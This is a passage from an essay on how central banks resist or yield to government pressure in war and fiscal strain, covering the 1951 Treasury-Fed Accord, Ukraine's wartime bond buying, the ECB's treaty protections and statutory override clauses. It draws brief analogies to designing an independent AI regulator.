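The fixed rates outlasted the war. Many officials expected the Depression to return, and they worried that a sudden rise in rates would hurt banks that held large amounts of government bonds. They also expected to lose if they challenged the Treasury. In May 1947 the directors of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank urged the Fed to act against inflation. The Board of Governors in Washington replied that the Treasury secretary would take the matter to the president, who would take it to Congress, and that the Fed's freedom of action would probably be "promptly terminated". Hetzel and Leach (2001), in *The Fiftieth Anniversary of the Treasury-Fed Accord*, think the board was right about this. The central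 banker in Lohmann's model also gives way because he expects to be overridden if he resists.

In April 1947 the Fed began paying the Treasury about 90 per cent of the Reserve Banks' earnings, expecting the Treasury to give up the fixed ⅜ per cent rate on Treasury bills in return. The Treasury accepted the money but kept putting off the decision. In July the Federal Open Market Committee ended the fixed bill rate without the Treasury's explicit agreement, but left the 2½ per cent ceiling on long-term bonds in place.

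Consumer prices rose by 8½ per cent in 1946, 14½ per cent in 1947 and 7¾ per cent in 1948. Economists disagree about how far the fixed interest rates were to blame. Toma (1992) argues in *Interest Rate Controls* that they caused no long-run inflation, because the Fed held only the bill rate below its market level and the ceiling on bond rates amounted to a promise of low inflation. Some of Garbade's figures support this. The Fed bought about $10 billion of bonds between mid-1947 and the end of 1948, but it reduced its holdings of bills by about $9 billion over the same period, and by 1949 prices were falling. The tenfold growth in the Fed's holdings during the war is harder to dismiss as a cause of inflation, though price controls and rationing hid much of its effect at the time.

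In January 1948 President Harry Truman declined to reappoint Marriner Eccles, who had chaired the board since 1934, and gave no reason. But Eccles also had a separate term as an ordinary governor that ran until 1958, and he surprised people by staying on the board.

### The break with Truman

The Korean War began in June 1950. In August the Federal Open Market Committee decided to raise the one-year rate from 1¼ to 1⅜ per cent. When Treasury Secretary John Snyder heard, he immediately announced a large new issue at the old rate, assuming the Fed would have to support it. The Fed bought the new issue at full price, which kept the Treasury's sale from failing. But it also sold its other short-term securities at lower prices, which raised market rates anyway. The plan came from Ralph Leach, then a new member of the Fed's staff and later Hetzel's co-author.

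Chinese troops entered the war in force in late November. Americans remembered the shortages of the Second World War and rushed to the shops, and over the next three months consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 21 per cent. Truman wanted a public promise that the 2½ per cent ceiling would hold. He had bought government bonds during the First World War and watched them lose value, and he thought it immoral to let that happen to a new generation of patriotic savers. On 4 December he wrote to Thomas McCabe, the Fed's chairman, that letting bond prices drop "is exactly what Mr. Stalin wants".

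On 18 January 1951 Snyder told a New York audience that McCabe had agreed to the ceiling. McCabe told his colleagues that he had not. Eccles testified to Congress a week later that the policy was turning the banking system into "an engine of inflation".

Truman then summoned the whole committee to the White House on 31 January, which no president had done before. As the members prepared, Governor James Vardaman, an old friend of Truman's, said that in such a period they were no longer civilian officials and that he would follow the wishes of the commander-in-chief. Allan Sproul, the president of the New York Fed, answered that this would turn the Fed into a bureau of the Treasury. At the meeting Truman spoke about fighting communism and keeping public confidence in government bonds, while McCabe spoke about the Fed's duty to keep the economy stable. One governor's memorandum of the discussion,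 which Sproul checked, recorded no promise to the president.

The next morning the White House announced that the Fed had pledged to keep government securities stable for as long as the emergency lasted. The Treasury added that this meant keeping them at present levels. Eccles, speaking on condition of anonymity, told reporters from *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times* that the Fed had made no pledge. Truman's staff then released a letter in which the president thanked McCabe for his "assurance".

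McCabe had gone home to Philadelphia for the weekend. Without asking anyone, Eccles gave the confidential memorandum to three newspapers, which published it on Sunday 4 February.

Hetzel and Leach find it inconceivable that McCabe had promised Truman anything, though they rely mainly on McCabe's good character. Snyder later testified that McCabe had reassured the president about the rate in January, and Vardaman sided with Snyder. The evidence against the White House is much better for the meeting of 31 January, because the committee wrote its record the same day.

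Publication did not make the Fed popular. Three senators telephoned McCabe to urge patience and wanted the committee to withdraw a firm letter it had sent Truman. The big banks would not support the Fed either. The committee refused to withdraw the letter and told the Treasury that from 19 February it would stop supporting bond prices in the existing way. Sproul recalled warning the Treasury that the Fed would act alone unless someone there could negotiate quickly.

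Snyder was in hospital for a cataract operation, so his assistant secretary, William McChesney Martin, negotiated for the Treasury. The two sides announced what became known as the Accord on the first weekend of March. The public statement was a single sentence about their common purpose, but the terms behind it were more specific:

- The Fed would leave its own lending rate at 1¾ per cent until the end of 1951.
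- The Treasury would offer holders of the 2½ per cent bonds a new bond that paid 2¾ per cent. They could not sell the new bond, but they could exchange it for a five-year note that they could sell.
- The Fed would support the price of those notes during the exchange, spending no more than $200 million.

The Fed spent the $200 million in three days. The Treasury asked for more, and the Fed refused.

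### Why the Fed won during a war

Truman still had the power of appointment. He asked McCabe to resign and replaced him with Martin, the Treasury's negotiator. Wall Street and the Fed's staff assumed that the Treasury had regained control of the Fed. Martin instead took the Fed's side and stayed on it. Truman said one word to him, "traitor", when they ran into each other on a New York street years later.

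That was partly luck, but Truman's political weakness also helped. He could not overrule the Fed without Congress, and Hetzel and Leach argue that he could not have won its support. Hetzel told Marketplace, in *How a divorce between the Treasury and Fed helped build the modern economy* (2022), that the Treasury realised this once the newspapers had printed the Fed's account. The senators' calls suggest that Congress was not eager to help the Fed either and mostly wanted the quarrel to stop. In April, Truman badly damaged himself politically by dismissing General Douglas MacArthur. That came too late to explain the Accord, but it may explain why he did not try to reverse it.

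Timing also helped the Fed. The Treasury had a lot of maturing debt to replace, and the public quarrel was unsettling the investors it needed to buy the new bonds. Giving the Fed what it wanted was the fastest way to end the uncertainty. In the opening section's model, the cost of override (*c*) had risen because the government needed a calm bond market.

The state of the budget probably mattered most. Congress had raised taxes sharply in September 1950 and again in January 1951, and Eccles told the committee in February that the Treasury had been running a surplus. The government wanted low interest rates, but it did not yet need the Fed to create money to pay for the war. If China's entry had led to the much larger war that Washington feared, the Fed might well have gone back to fixing rates. Sproul had conceded to Snyder in January that large deficits might make a fixed rate necessary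 again, though at a higher level.

### Sargent and Wallace's arithmetic

In *Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic*, Sargent and Wallace (1981) explained why a government's budget can keep a central bank from controlling inflation, even when the bank has every legal power it needs. They assumed that the government decides its future deficits first and never changes them, so the central bank has to set monetary policy around those deficits.

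A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. A government can cover its spending with taxes, with borrowing or with newly created money. Let *b* be its debt and *d* its primary deficit (the deficit before interest payments), both as shares of GDP. Let *r* be the real interest rate and *g* the economy's growth rate. To keep the debt from growing faster than the economy, the government must raise this share of GDP each year by creating money:

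*d* + (*r* − *g*)*b*

Suppose the debt equals 100 per cent of GDP, the primary deficit is 1 per cent, the interest rate is 4 per cent and growth is 2 per cent. Interest costs 4 per cent of GDP, so the government has to finance 5 per cent in all. Because the economy is growing, the government can borrow 2 per cent without raising the debt ratio. The other 3 per cent has to come from new money.

The monetary base, which is cash plus the reserves that banks keep at the central bank, is small and might be 10 per cent of GDP. Creating 3 per cent of GDP in new money each year would then expand the base by about 30 per cent a year, and with 2 per cent economic growth, prices would rise by roughly 28 per cent. People hold less cash when it loses value that quickly. If the base shrank to 6 per cent of GDP, it would have to grow by 50 per cent a year to raise the same amount.

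Suppose instead that the central bank refuses to create any money for ten years. The government borrows the missing 3 per cent of GDP each year and pays interest on that borrowing, so after a decade its debt is about 133 per cent of GDP. If lenders will then lend no more, the central bank must create about 3.7 per cent of GDP a year. The monetary base must grow by 37 per cent a year instead of 30, so the ten-year refusal has made the eventual inflation worse.

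Sargent and Wallace also gave what they called a "spectacular" example, in which tight money raises inflation immediately because people foresee later inflation and get rid of their cash early. *Recalculating Sargent and Wallace's "Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic"* (Werning, 2024) found a variant of this example with even stronger results. *Is It Time for Some Unpleasant Monetarist Arithmetic?* (Andolfatto, 2021) showed in a different model that a central bank's attempt to lower inflation can backfire if the government will not adjust its budget.

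The result depends on two assumptions, either of which can fail. If growth exceeds the interest rate, the second term turns negative and the government can run a modest deficit indefinitely without creating money. If the legislature raises taxes enough to produce a primary surplus of 2 per cent of GDP, the sum in the example falls to zero. The outcome therefore depends on whether the bank or the government can hold out longer. A central bank that refuses to create money may frighten the legislature into raising taxes, or the debt may keep growing.

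The Fed's experience fits the model only loosely. In 1950 it was creating money to defend an interest rate, not to cover a deficit, which is one reason it could stop without bankrupting anyone. The Reichsbank in January 1939 is closer, since Hitler had no intention of cutting his spending on arms. (For an AI regulator, a government's need to stay ahead of a rival could take the place of its need for money.)

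### Evidence from other wars

The best statistical work on war and central banks covers a period before anyone expected central banks to be independent in the modern sense. Poast collected bond yields for 34 countries between 1816 and 1914, giving up to 1,449 country-year observations. He measured each government's extra cost of borrowing as the gap between the yield on its long-term bonds and the yield on British ones. He compared countries with and without a central bank, in wartime and in peace, controlling for factors such as political institutions, past defaults and use of the gold standard.

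In wartime, the average gap was 0.92 percentage points. In the estimate Poast highlights, having a central bank reduced it by 0.24 points, or 26 per cent. Once he allowed for differences between countries and for trends over time, a central bank had no clear effect in peacetime. In *Your word and your bond*, Knight used data from the same century and found that central banks also lowered borrowing costs in civil wars.

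The 26 per cent is at the high end of Poast's results. He ran nine versions of the analysis, and most of the others that use similar controls imply a reduction of between 0.1 and 0.2 points. Only the United States and Spain gained or lost a central bank often enough to allow much before-and-after comparison, so the result depends mostly on comparisons between countries. Most importantly, Poast measured whether a country had a central bank, not whether the bank could refuse the government anything.

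In Poast's account, lenders trust the central bank to punish a default because it is the government's only direct lender, and the government keeps the bank because it wants cheap credit. Poast suggests that Andrew Jackson could destroy the Second Bank of the United States in the 1830s because his government was paying off its debts and had little need of a lender. Of the 46 central banks founded before 1930 on Poast's list, 33 still exist. War therefore seems to protect a central bank's existence by making the bank useful to the government, but that usefulness does not by itself protect the bank's freedom to refuse the government's demands.

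### How Ukraine's central bank stopped

Ukrainian law forbids the central bank to lend to the state. Parliament had to waive that ban temporarily before the bank could buy its first 20 billion hryvnias of war bonds on 8 March 2022, as the bank explained in *NBU Buys UAH 20 Billion of War Bonds in Second Such Purchase* (2022). The Fed needed no change in the law to fix interest rates in 1942, so there was no suspended rule to restore in 1945.

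The bank had promised to limit its purchases, but in June it bought 105 billion hryvnias of bonds, more than in April and May combined. Ukrinform's *NBU buys gov't military bonds worth UAH 225B since early March* reports that the bank's deputy governor, Serhiy Nikolaychuk, gave two reasons: foreign aid was arriving late, and the government would not pay the interest that private investors wanted. Snyder had taken the same attitude to interest on American bonds. "We cannot be the only source," the Ukrainian bank's first deputy governor said in June, according to Zinets's *Ukraine's central bank buys over $2bln worth of war bonds*.

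The National Bank of Ukraine raised its main interest rate from 10 to 25 per cent in June 2022, and in October it agreed a plan with the finance ministry to revive the market for government bonds. It had bought 400 billion hryvnias' worth of bonds by the end of the year, according to the *NBU 2022 Annual Report*. Judging by figures in The Ukrainian Week, that was about a third of the budget's financing since March, while foreign money covered 46 per cent. The bank then stopped buying, and in 2023 the government raised the equivalent of 566 billion hryvnias at bond auctions.

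In the formula, foreign aid reduced the part of Ukraine's deficit that the central bank might have to cover, as higher taxes did for the United States in 1951. Military alliances are the best predictor of which countries get such help in wartime. NBER's *Governments and Global Credit Markets* (2026) reports that, in two centuries of data, official wartime lending to allies was about 175 per cent higher than lending to other countries.

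Ukraine's central bank is still exposed if the aid stops. In *Everything has its price*, Nikolaychuk put the 2026 budget deficit at 19 per cent of GDP and the gap in external financing for 2026 and 2027 at $37.4 billion. The bank and the ministry's fallback plan involved tighter monetary policy and a slower recovery. By summer 2026 the bank's governor expected about $54 billion of aid that year, which he said would cover the deficit without creating money.

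### The American argument in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 President Donald Trump demanded lower interest rates, partly because high rates were costing the government hundreds of billions of dollars. His argument was close to Truman's, although the country was not fighting a major war. That same year he tried to remove Lisa Cook from the Fed's board. In January 2026 Janet Yellen, who had led both the Fed and the Treasury, warned a meeting of economists that the conditions for fiscal dominance were strengthening.

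The worked example shows why economists took the risk seriously. American government debt held by the public was about as large as the economy, and the primary deficit was well above 1 per cent of GDP. The uncertain number is *r* − *g*, the interest rate on the debt minus the economy's growth rate. Andolfatto's model explains how large deficits could coexist with low inflation and low interest rates, as they did for much of the 2010s. The same deficits become harder to sustain when interest rates rise above the growth rate.

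Kevin Warsh, whom Trump later nominated to chair the Fed, called in 2025 for a new Accord. An agreement on how much government debt the Fed should hold could limit the Fed's purchases or bring back something like the arrangement of 1942. FedFin, a firm that analyses financial policy, received questions about whether Trump's Treasury could revoke the old Accord and take back control of monetary policy.

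Revoking the 1951 Treasury-Federal Reserve Accord would not give the Treasury legal power over interest rates, because the Treasury had none before the Accord. The Federal Open Market Committee went along with the Treasury's wishes, at first to help win the war and later because it expected Congress to side with the president. A president who wanted to restore that arrangement would need a majority on the committee or a Congress willing to change the law.

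## The European Central Bank's protection by treaty

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the 21 countries that use the euro. No single legislature could take away its independence, as Congress could the Fed's, because that independence rests on treaties that all 27 members of the European Union would have to agree to change. Probably no other central bank's independence is so strongly entrenched. In late 2025 the ECB refused to help finance a country at war.

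### What the treaties protect

The drafters of the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 took the Bundesbank as their model, but they gave the new bank protection that the German one had lacked. Three articles of the present treaty, which EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) reproduces, do most of the work:

- *Article 130* bars the ECB, the national central banks and everyone on their governing bodies from seeking or taking instructions from EU institutions, governments or anybody else. Governments also promise not to try to influence them.
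- *Article 123* bars these banks from giving governments overdrafts or any other credit, and from buying debt directly from them. Economists call this monetary financing.
- *Article 282* makes the ECB a legal person in its own right, independent in using its powers and managing its finances.

Unlike the Reichsbank's law of 1922, Article 123 restrains the ECB as well as governments, so an ECB president who sympathises with a government's request for money must still refuse it.

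The *Statute of the European System of Central Banks* (EUR-Lex, 2016), a protocol with the same legal force as the EU treaties, sets the rules on terms of office and voting. The six members of the ECB's Executive Board serve a single term of eight years. National leaders choose them, but only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can remove them. It can do so only at the bank's request, and only for serious misconduct or because a member no longer meets the conditions of the job.

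The governors of the national central banks hold the other seats on the Governing Council, which sets interest rates. They serve terms of at least five years. Their own countries can dismiss them, but only on the same two grounds. The governor or the Governing Council can challenge a dismissal at the Court within two months.

It would also be difficult to disable the bank by cutting off its funding or denying it a quorum. The national central banks, not governments, supply its capital. The Governing Council normally needs two thirds of its voting members for a quorum, but if too few attend, the president can call an extraordinary meeting that can make decisions without a quorum.

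The ban on second terms removes one reason for board members to please politicians, but the hope of promotion to president may give them another. In December 2025 a journalist asked the bank's president, Christine Lagarde, whether a sitting board member could succeed her. According to the transcript in the ECB's *Monetary policy statement* (2025), she replied that lawyers had thought this impossible when the question came up about two earlier members, but that somebody should look at it again.

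### How to change the rules

Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union sets out how the EU's treaties can be amended (European Union, 2012). Every government must agree to the new text, and every country must then ratify it under its own constitution, which can require a referendum. A quicker procedure covers the part of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that contains Articles 123 and 130. It lets national leaders skip the formal conference, but they must still agree unanimously and every country must still approve the change.

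Some of the Statute is easier to change. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of ministers can amend the articles on statistics, accounts, staff and several of the bank's operations by ordinary legislation, once they have a recommendation from the ECB or have consulted it. This procedure covers Article 18, which lets the bank trade securities and lend against collateral, but not the articles on instructions, terms of office, removal and lending to governments. Ordinary legislation could therefore narrow the bank's tools without changing the articles that protect its independence.

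The bank tried to use this procedure in 2017 to gain more power over clearing houses, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. It withdrew the request in 2019, partly because it thought the lawmakers' changes to its text threatened its independence.

### Fraud inspectors and a suspended governor

In 1999 the EU set up an anti-fraud office, OLAF, with the power to investigate inside every EU body. The ECB decided that only its own auditors would investigate fraud within the bank, and the Commission, the EU's executive, sued. In *Commission v ECB* (2003), the bank argued that its independence barred OLAF from investigating it.

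The Court annulled the bank's decision. It held that independence shields the ECB from political pressure when it carries out its own tasks, but does not exempt it from the rest of EU law. In 2004 the bank adopted rules for OLAF's investigations. It gave up little by doing so, because OLAF had no say over interest rates. An overseer that refuses outside fraud checks gives its opponents an easy argument against it.

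Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, came closer to being dismissed. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested him on suspicion of taking a bribe connected with a private bank. It released him two days later but barred him from doing his job. He and the ECB both went to the Court. Latvia argued that the removal rules did not apply, because the ban was temporary and Rimšēvičs was still governor.

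In *Rimšēvičs and ECB v Latvia* (2019) the Court rejected that argument, because a government could otherwise get rid of a governor by suspending him. The judges asked Latvia for its evidence, found it too weak to support the accusation, and annulled the suspension themselves. This was unusual, because the Court normally declares that a country has broken EU law and leaves the country to put it right.

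Rimšēvičs went back to work and finished his term that December. In 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to six years in prison, and he appealed. It is uncomfortable that the rule protected a man later found corrupt, but the Court of Justice had only required evidence before a state removed a governor from the Governing Council. It had never declared him innocent. The year that passed between his arrest and the judgment is more worrying, because a government that only wanted a governor out of the way for six months would have succeeded.

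### When is buying bonds the same as lending?

Article 123 bars the ECB from buying government bonds directly from governments, but not from investors. In 2012, when investors feared that the euro might break up and were charging Spain and Italy high interest, the ECB announced the Outright Monetary Transactions programme. Under the programme, the ECB would buy a troubled country's short-term bonds, with no limit set in advance, if the country accepted conditions from the euro area's bailout fund.

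Peter Gauweiler, a conservative politician from Bavaria, was one of thousands of Germans who complained to their Federal Constitutional Court, which then made its first referral to the Court of Justice. In *Gauweiler* (2015), the Court of Justice approved the programme as monetary policy because the bank needed its interest rates to take effect in every euro country.

The judges added, though, that a purchase from an investor breaks Article 123 if it has the same effect as a purchase from the government. An investor who knew that the ECB would buy a new bond the next morning would just be passing it along from the government. The ECB must therefore keep investors unsure, for example by waiting a while after each new issue and not announcing what it will buy.

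The German court accepted this in 2016. The ECB has never used the programme, as Lagarde told MEPs in the European Parliament's *Monetary Dialogue with Christine Lagarde* (2025). An AI statute could borrow the Court's test by counting any use of a model as a release if it has the effect of one. That would cover a contractor who runs an untested model for government agencies.

*Weiss* (2018) was about bonds that the bank did buy. In 2015 the bank began buying public-sector bonds to try to raise inflation, which was too low, and by late 2019 it had bought more than €2 trillion worth. The Court of Justice approved this programme too, pointing to limits the bank had set for itself. The bank spread its purchases among countries according to their shares in the ECB's capital, and it generally took no more than a third of any bond issue.

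### The German court's ruling of 5 May 2020

The German judges had also referred *Weiss* to the Court of Justice, and this time they rejected its answer. By seven votes to one, they called the Court's reasoning incomprehensible and held that its ruling did not bind Germany. They objected that the ECB had never shown that it had weighed the benefits of its purchases against side effects such as lower returns for savers. Unless the Governing Council showed this within three months, the Bundesbank would have to stop taking part in the purchases. The judges did not find a breach of Article 123.

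This put the Bundesbank under conflicting obligations, because Article 130 forbids it to take instructions from any outside body and Germany's highest court had just given it one. The ECB did not recognise the court's authority over it and never replied formally. But its Governing Council discussed the side effects at its June meeting, published an account of the discussion and let the Bundesbank pass unpublished documents to the German government and parliament. The finance minister and the Bundestag then said they were satisfied.

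The purchases continued throughout. The Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany in 2021 and closed them that December, after the German government formally accepted that EU law takes precedence. The settlement was a sensible if evasive compromise, but it depended on the German government supporting the ECB. A hostile government could have used the same judgment to withdraw its central bank from the purchases.

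### Did the purchases hollow out the ban?

Critics of the ECB think the ban on monetary financing had become a formality by then. In March 2020 the bank launched a pandemic programme that dropped the one-third limit, which the Court had relied on less than two years earlier. At the peak, the ECB and the national central banks owned roughly a third of the euro area's government debt. A finance minister who sells a bond to a commercial bank, which sells it to the central bank a few weeks later, gets much the same help as one who borrows directly from the central bank.

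The critics are right about the effect on borrowing costs. The bank had relaxed its own rule in an emergency and was the main judge of whether the emergency justified it. Lagarde replies that flexible purchases steadied the markets and protected price stability, and that the bank stopped replacing maturing pandemic bonds at the end of 2024. The remaining distinction is that the bank chose when to buy, how much and for how long, and governments could not make it continue. In 2025 the Commission asked for something different.

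### The loan that the ECB would not back

EU sanctions have frozen about €210 billion of the Russian central bank's assets since 2022. Of this, €193 billion is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for investors around the world, according to the Centre for European Reform's *The Ukraine Reparations Loan*. By late 2025 Ukraine was running short of cash, and the Commission proposed to borrow Russia's money from Euroclear and lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations.

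If the sanctions ended first, Euroclear would owe Russia its money immediately but would not have it. EU governments would guarantee the debt, but they could not raise such a sum in a few days. Commission officials therefore asked whether the ECB could lend to Euroclear's banking arm in the meantime, according to The Irish Times' *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan* (2025). The ECB told them this was impossible.

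Central banks often lend to commercial banks that run short of cash, so the request had an acceptable legal form. But in its internal analysis, the ECB judged the request by its effect, unlike the Reichsbank, which had judged Mefo bills by their form. The governments would owe the money under their guarantees, and if the central bank paid it for them, that would amount to lending to them. "We cannot monetise the obligations of the Member States," Lagarde told the European Parliament on 3 December.

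The backstop would also have taken away the control that the ECB kept when it bought bonds. The bank would have had to pay whenever the sanctions lapsed and the governments could not find the cash. The Fed's 1942 promise to buyers of Treasury bills was similarly open-ended.

On 18 December a journalist asked Lagarde whether the Ukrainian people's right to live in peace should outweigh "purely factual legal considerations". She answered that Europe prides itself on the rule of law and that political leaders would find a solution. She said the decision was theirs, but that nobody could expect her to approve in advance a scheme that broke the treaty. The treaty let her answer without arguing about the war, which a central banker with more discretion would have had to do.

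### What EU governments did instead

The Commission did not contest the ECB's refusal. On 2 December it admitted it had asked for the ECB's help and said it would look for "alternative solutions", according to *ECB declines to provide emergency liquidity for reparations loan to Ukraine* (2025). Belgium, which feared it would end up owing Russia the money, wanted unlimited guarantees from the other governments and did not get them. At their December summit, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027, which the EU would borrow on the markets against its own budget. They exempted Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia from the cost (European Council, 2025).

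Hungary then delayed the last legal step until April 2026 (South China Morning Post, *EU approves US$106 billion loan to Ukraine after Hungary lifts veto*, 2026). Ukraine received the first €3 billion in June. In a letter to MEPs, the ECB (2026) put the loan at about 0.5 per cent of the EU's GDP and the interest at about €3 billion a year from 2028. In November the Commission proposed borrowing up to €45 billion more, most of it for military aid (The Brussels Times, *EU proposes €45b funding boost for Ukraine amidst €70b shortfall in 2027*, 2026).

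This case is the best evidence that treaty protection can hold against a security argument, but the pressure on the bank was fairly mild. Governments could raise the money through joint borrowing instead, which they could easily afford. The bank also had its own reasons to dislike the plan. Lagarde warned MEPs that Euroclear holds more than €40 trillion for its clients, including other governments, and that a threat to it could spread through the financial system. Nobody threatened to punish the bank for refusing. The pressure would have been much greater if joint borrowing had been impossible and Kyiv had been about to fall.

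Governments did bypass another treaty rule that month. EU sanctions lapse unless all 27 countries renew them every six months. On 12 December, ministers instead froze the Russian assets indefinitely under Article 122, a clause for economic difficulties that needs only a qualified majority. OSW's *A bitter compromise over EU's financial assistance to Ukraine* (2025) explains that this protected the freeze from a Hungarian or Slovak veto, while Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes the dispute over whether Article 122 allows the freeze.

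Governments got around the unanimity requirement by using a second article. Article 123 is harder to get around because it is a flat prohibition, and because the European Central Bank, which would have to break it, has its own lawyers and can refuse to pay.

### Paying for Europe's rearmament

European governments are also borrowing heavily for their own defence, and the EU has loosened its budget rules to let them. At the December hearing, Markus Ferber, a German MEP, told Lagarde that some people were openly calling on the ECB to cut interest rates or buy bonds again to help indebted countries, and that the exemption for defence spending would push debts higher. Lagarde answered that repairing public finances was not the bank's job. Asked about defence debt in particular, she said much would depend on how productive the investment was and whether governments bought from European suppliers.

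Article 123 limits what the ECB may do about government debt, but not how much governments borrow. If investors stopped lending to a large euro country in the middle of rearmament, the ECB could let the crisis spread or buy that country's bonds from investors. Such purchases could be lawful under *Gauweiler*, but the bank would then face fiscal dominance, in which a government's financing needs constrain monetary policy.

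The bank has tried to prepare for this with a programme, created in 2022, to buy the bonds of countries whose borrowing costs rise without good reason. Before buying, it checks, among other things, whether the country complies with EU budget rules. But EU governments and lawmakers write those rules and have already made room in them for defence spending, so they can weaken this safeguard without amending the bank's Statute.

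The dispute over Italy's gold is a smaller example of a gap in the treaty. In late 2025 the governing majority proposed a law declaring that the Bank of Italy's gold, worth about €300 billion, belonged to the Italian people. The ECB objected, as it had to a similar idea in 2019. Lagarde conceded that the treaty does not mention who owns a central bank's reserves. The treaty gives the central bank only the right to hold and manage them, which the ECB considers enough to keep the gold out of the budget.

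### Mistakes, and the clauses for war

Entrenchment protects bad decisions as well as good ones. The ECB raised interest rates in July 2008 and twice in 2011, each time as the euro area was sliding into recession, and no parliament could make it change course. But it reversed those increases within months, and an institution can correct its own misjudgements much faster than 27 countries can correct an error in a treaty.

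The ban on monetary financing may be such an error. *Interest rates, not the money supply* (Orphal et al., 2022) traces the euro's rules to Sargent and Wallace's paper and argues that that paper's core claims no longer hold, because modern central banks steer interest rates and not the quantity of money. This is a good reason to doubt that every purchase of government debt ends in inflation, but a weaker reason to drop the ban, since a finance minister facing an election would want cheap credit under either theory.

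The treaty's rigidity would be a more serious problem in war. If Russia attacked Estonia, the Estonian parliament could not lawfully suspend the lending ban, whereas Ukraine's parliament suspended its own in 2022. This suggests entrenching very little for an AI overseer, perhaps independence, job security and access to the models, but not the tests or thresholds, which would be out of date before anyone could ratify a change.

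The treaties contain provisions for security and war. Article 346 lets a country withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests, and take measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in the arms trade. Article 347 requires countries to consult one another when one of them takes emergency measures because of war, a threat of war or serious internal disorder, so that the common market keeps working. If a country misuses either article, the Commission can take that country to the Court of Justice, which hears such cases in private.

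Neither article mentions the ECB or suspends Article 123, and the Court has generally read security exceptions narrowly. But it has never had to decide whether a country under attack may order its own central bank to lend, and it has hardly ruled on the war clause. Greece used an earlier version of the clause in 1994 to defend a trade embargo on Macedonia, and the case ended without a judgment after Greece lifted the embargo.

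An invaded government would probably take the money first and argue about Article 347 afterwards. The ECB could sue the national central bank, but only after giving it time to respond and comply, and by then the government would have spent the money. There is even less room for legal dispute under the EU's AI Act, because it excludes national security from its scope altogether.

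## Laws that write the override down

The EU treaties give governments no lawful way to overrule the European Central Bank. Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand have written into law how a government may overrule its central bank, but none has ever used the power. Two American environmental laws also contain overrides for national security. Both overrides went unused for decades until the Trump administration applied them to about 200 industrial plants and to all federally regulated oil and gas activity in the Gulf of Mexico.

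### The Coyne affair

In the late 1950s it was unclear who was responsible for interest rates in Canada. James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, kept money tight while unemployment rose to about 7 per cent. The finance minister, Donald Fleming, told Parliament that monetary policy was the bank's business, which let him escape blame for the policy without changing it. From 1959 Coyne also made speeches around the country criticizing Canada's reliance on foreign capital, and the government took them as attacks on its policies.

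Fleming had no legal power to instruct the bank, and Coyne's seven-year term ran until the end of 1961. In May 1961 Fleming asked him to resign anyway. Coyne refused and went to the newspapers. The government then introduced a bill declaring his office vacant, and complained about a generous pension that the bank's board had granted him. The Conservative majority in the House of Commons passed the bill without letting Coyne testify. The Senate, where the Liberals had a majority, gave him a hearing and rejected the bill on 13 July. Coyne then resigned, because he had wanted the chance to defend himself and had now had it.

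His successor, Louis Rasminsky, publicly stated his terms for taking the job. The bank would run monetary policy, but if a serious disagreement persisted, the government should be able to direct the bank. A governor who could not carry out the order in good conscience should resign. In 1967 Parliament wrote the directive power into the Bank of Canada Act. The minister must consult the governor and get the cabinet's approval, and the directive must be written, specific and limited to a stated period.

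The clause gave the government a new power to overrule the bank. It also meant that finance ministers could no longer use Fleming's excuse, because a minister who can overrule the bank and doesn't has accepted its policy.

### Six override clauses compared

| Law | Who may act | On what finding | For how long | What becomes public | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada Act, section 14 | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | A disagreement that consultation has not settled | A period stated in the directive | The directive, at once in the official gazette and within 15 days in Parliament | None |
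| Bank of England Act 1998, section 19 | Treasury, after consulting the governor | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | 28 days unless both Houses approve, and three months at most | The order, laid before Parliament | None |
| Australia's Reserve Bank Act, section 11 | Cabinet, on the treasurer's recommendation | The treasurer and the bank's board have tried to agree and failed | No fixed limit | The order, the government's reasons and the board's own statement | None |
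| New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act 1989, section 12 | Cabinet, on the minister's advice | None, but the order must name a different economic objective | Up to 12 months, renewable | The order, in the official gazette and in Parliament | None |
| US Endangered Species Act, section 7(j) | A committee of officials, which must agree if the defence secretary makes the finding | An exemption is "necessary for reasons of national security" | No fixed limit | The committee's order | Once, in 2026 |
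| US Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | The president | The technology is "not available" and an exemption serves national security | Two years, renewable | A report to Congress on each exemption | 202 facilities by October 2026 |

Australia's version is unusual because it gives the overseer a right of reply. The treasurer must put the board's statement before Parliament along with the government's own, and must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy.

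In 2023 an independent review recommended that Australia repeal the clause, and the government introduced a bill to do so. Former treasurers from both main parties objected that an elected government should keep the final say. In September 2024 the Greens, whose votes could pass the bill in the Senate, demanded that the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, use the power to cut interest rates. He refused. The reform Parliament passed that November kept an override.

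That refusal is better evidence than the long record of disuse, because someone with political leverage had asked a treasurer to use the clause and the treasurer had to refuse publicly. In most other years, the governments had easier ways to get what they wanted. New Zealand's ministers renegotiated the central bank's inflation target several times. In Canada, Governor John Crow left in 1994 after a single term because he and a new finance minister could not agree on a target. Disuse is most misleading in Britain's case. A 1946 law let the Treasury give the Bank of England directions, but the Treasury never formally used it because chancellors decided interest rates anyway for the next half century and the Bank complied.

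### The whale and the oil wells

The Endangered Species Act forbids federal agencies to approve projects that are likely to wipe out a protected species. Congress added an exemption process in 1978, after the act had halted a dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish. It set up a committee of at least seven senior officials, known as the "God Squad". After an application, a hearing and a report, the committee can exempt a project if it finds that no reasonable alternative exists and at least five members vote in favour. Under Section 7(j), however, the committee "shall" grant an exemption if the secretary of defence finds that national security requires it. The Congressional Research Service's *ESA "God Squad" Exemption for Gulf Oil and Gas Activities* (2026) notes that the statute neither defines national security nor specifies what the finding must contain.

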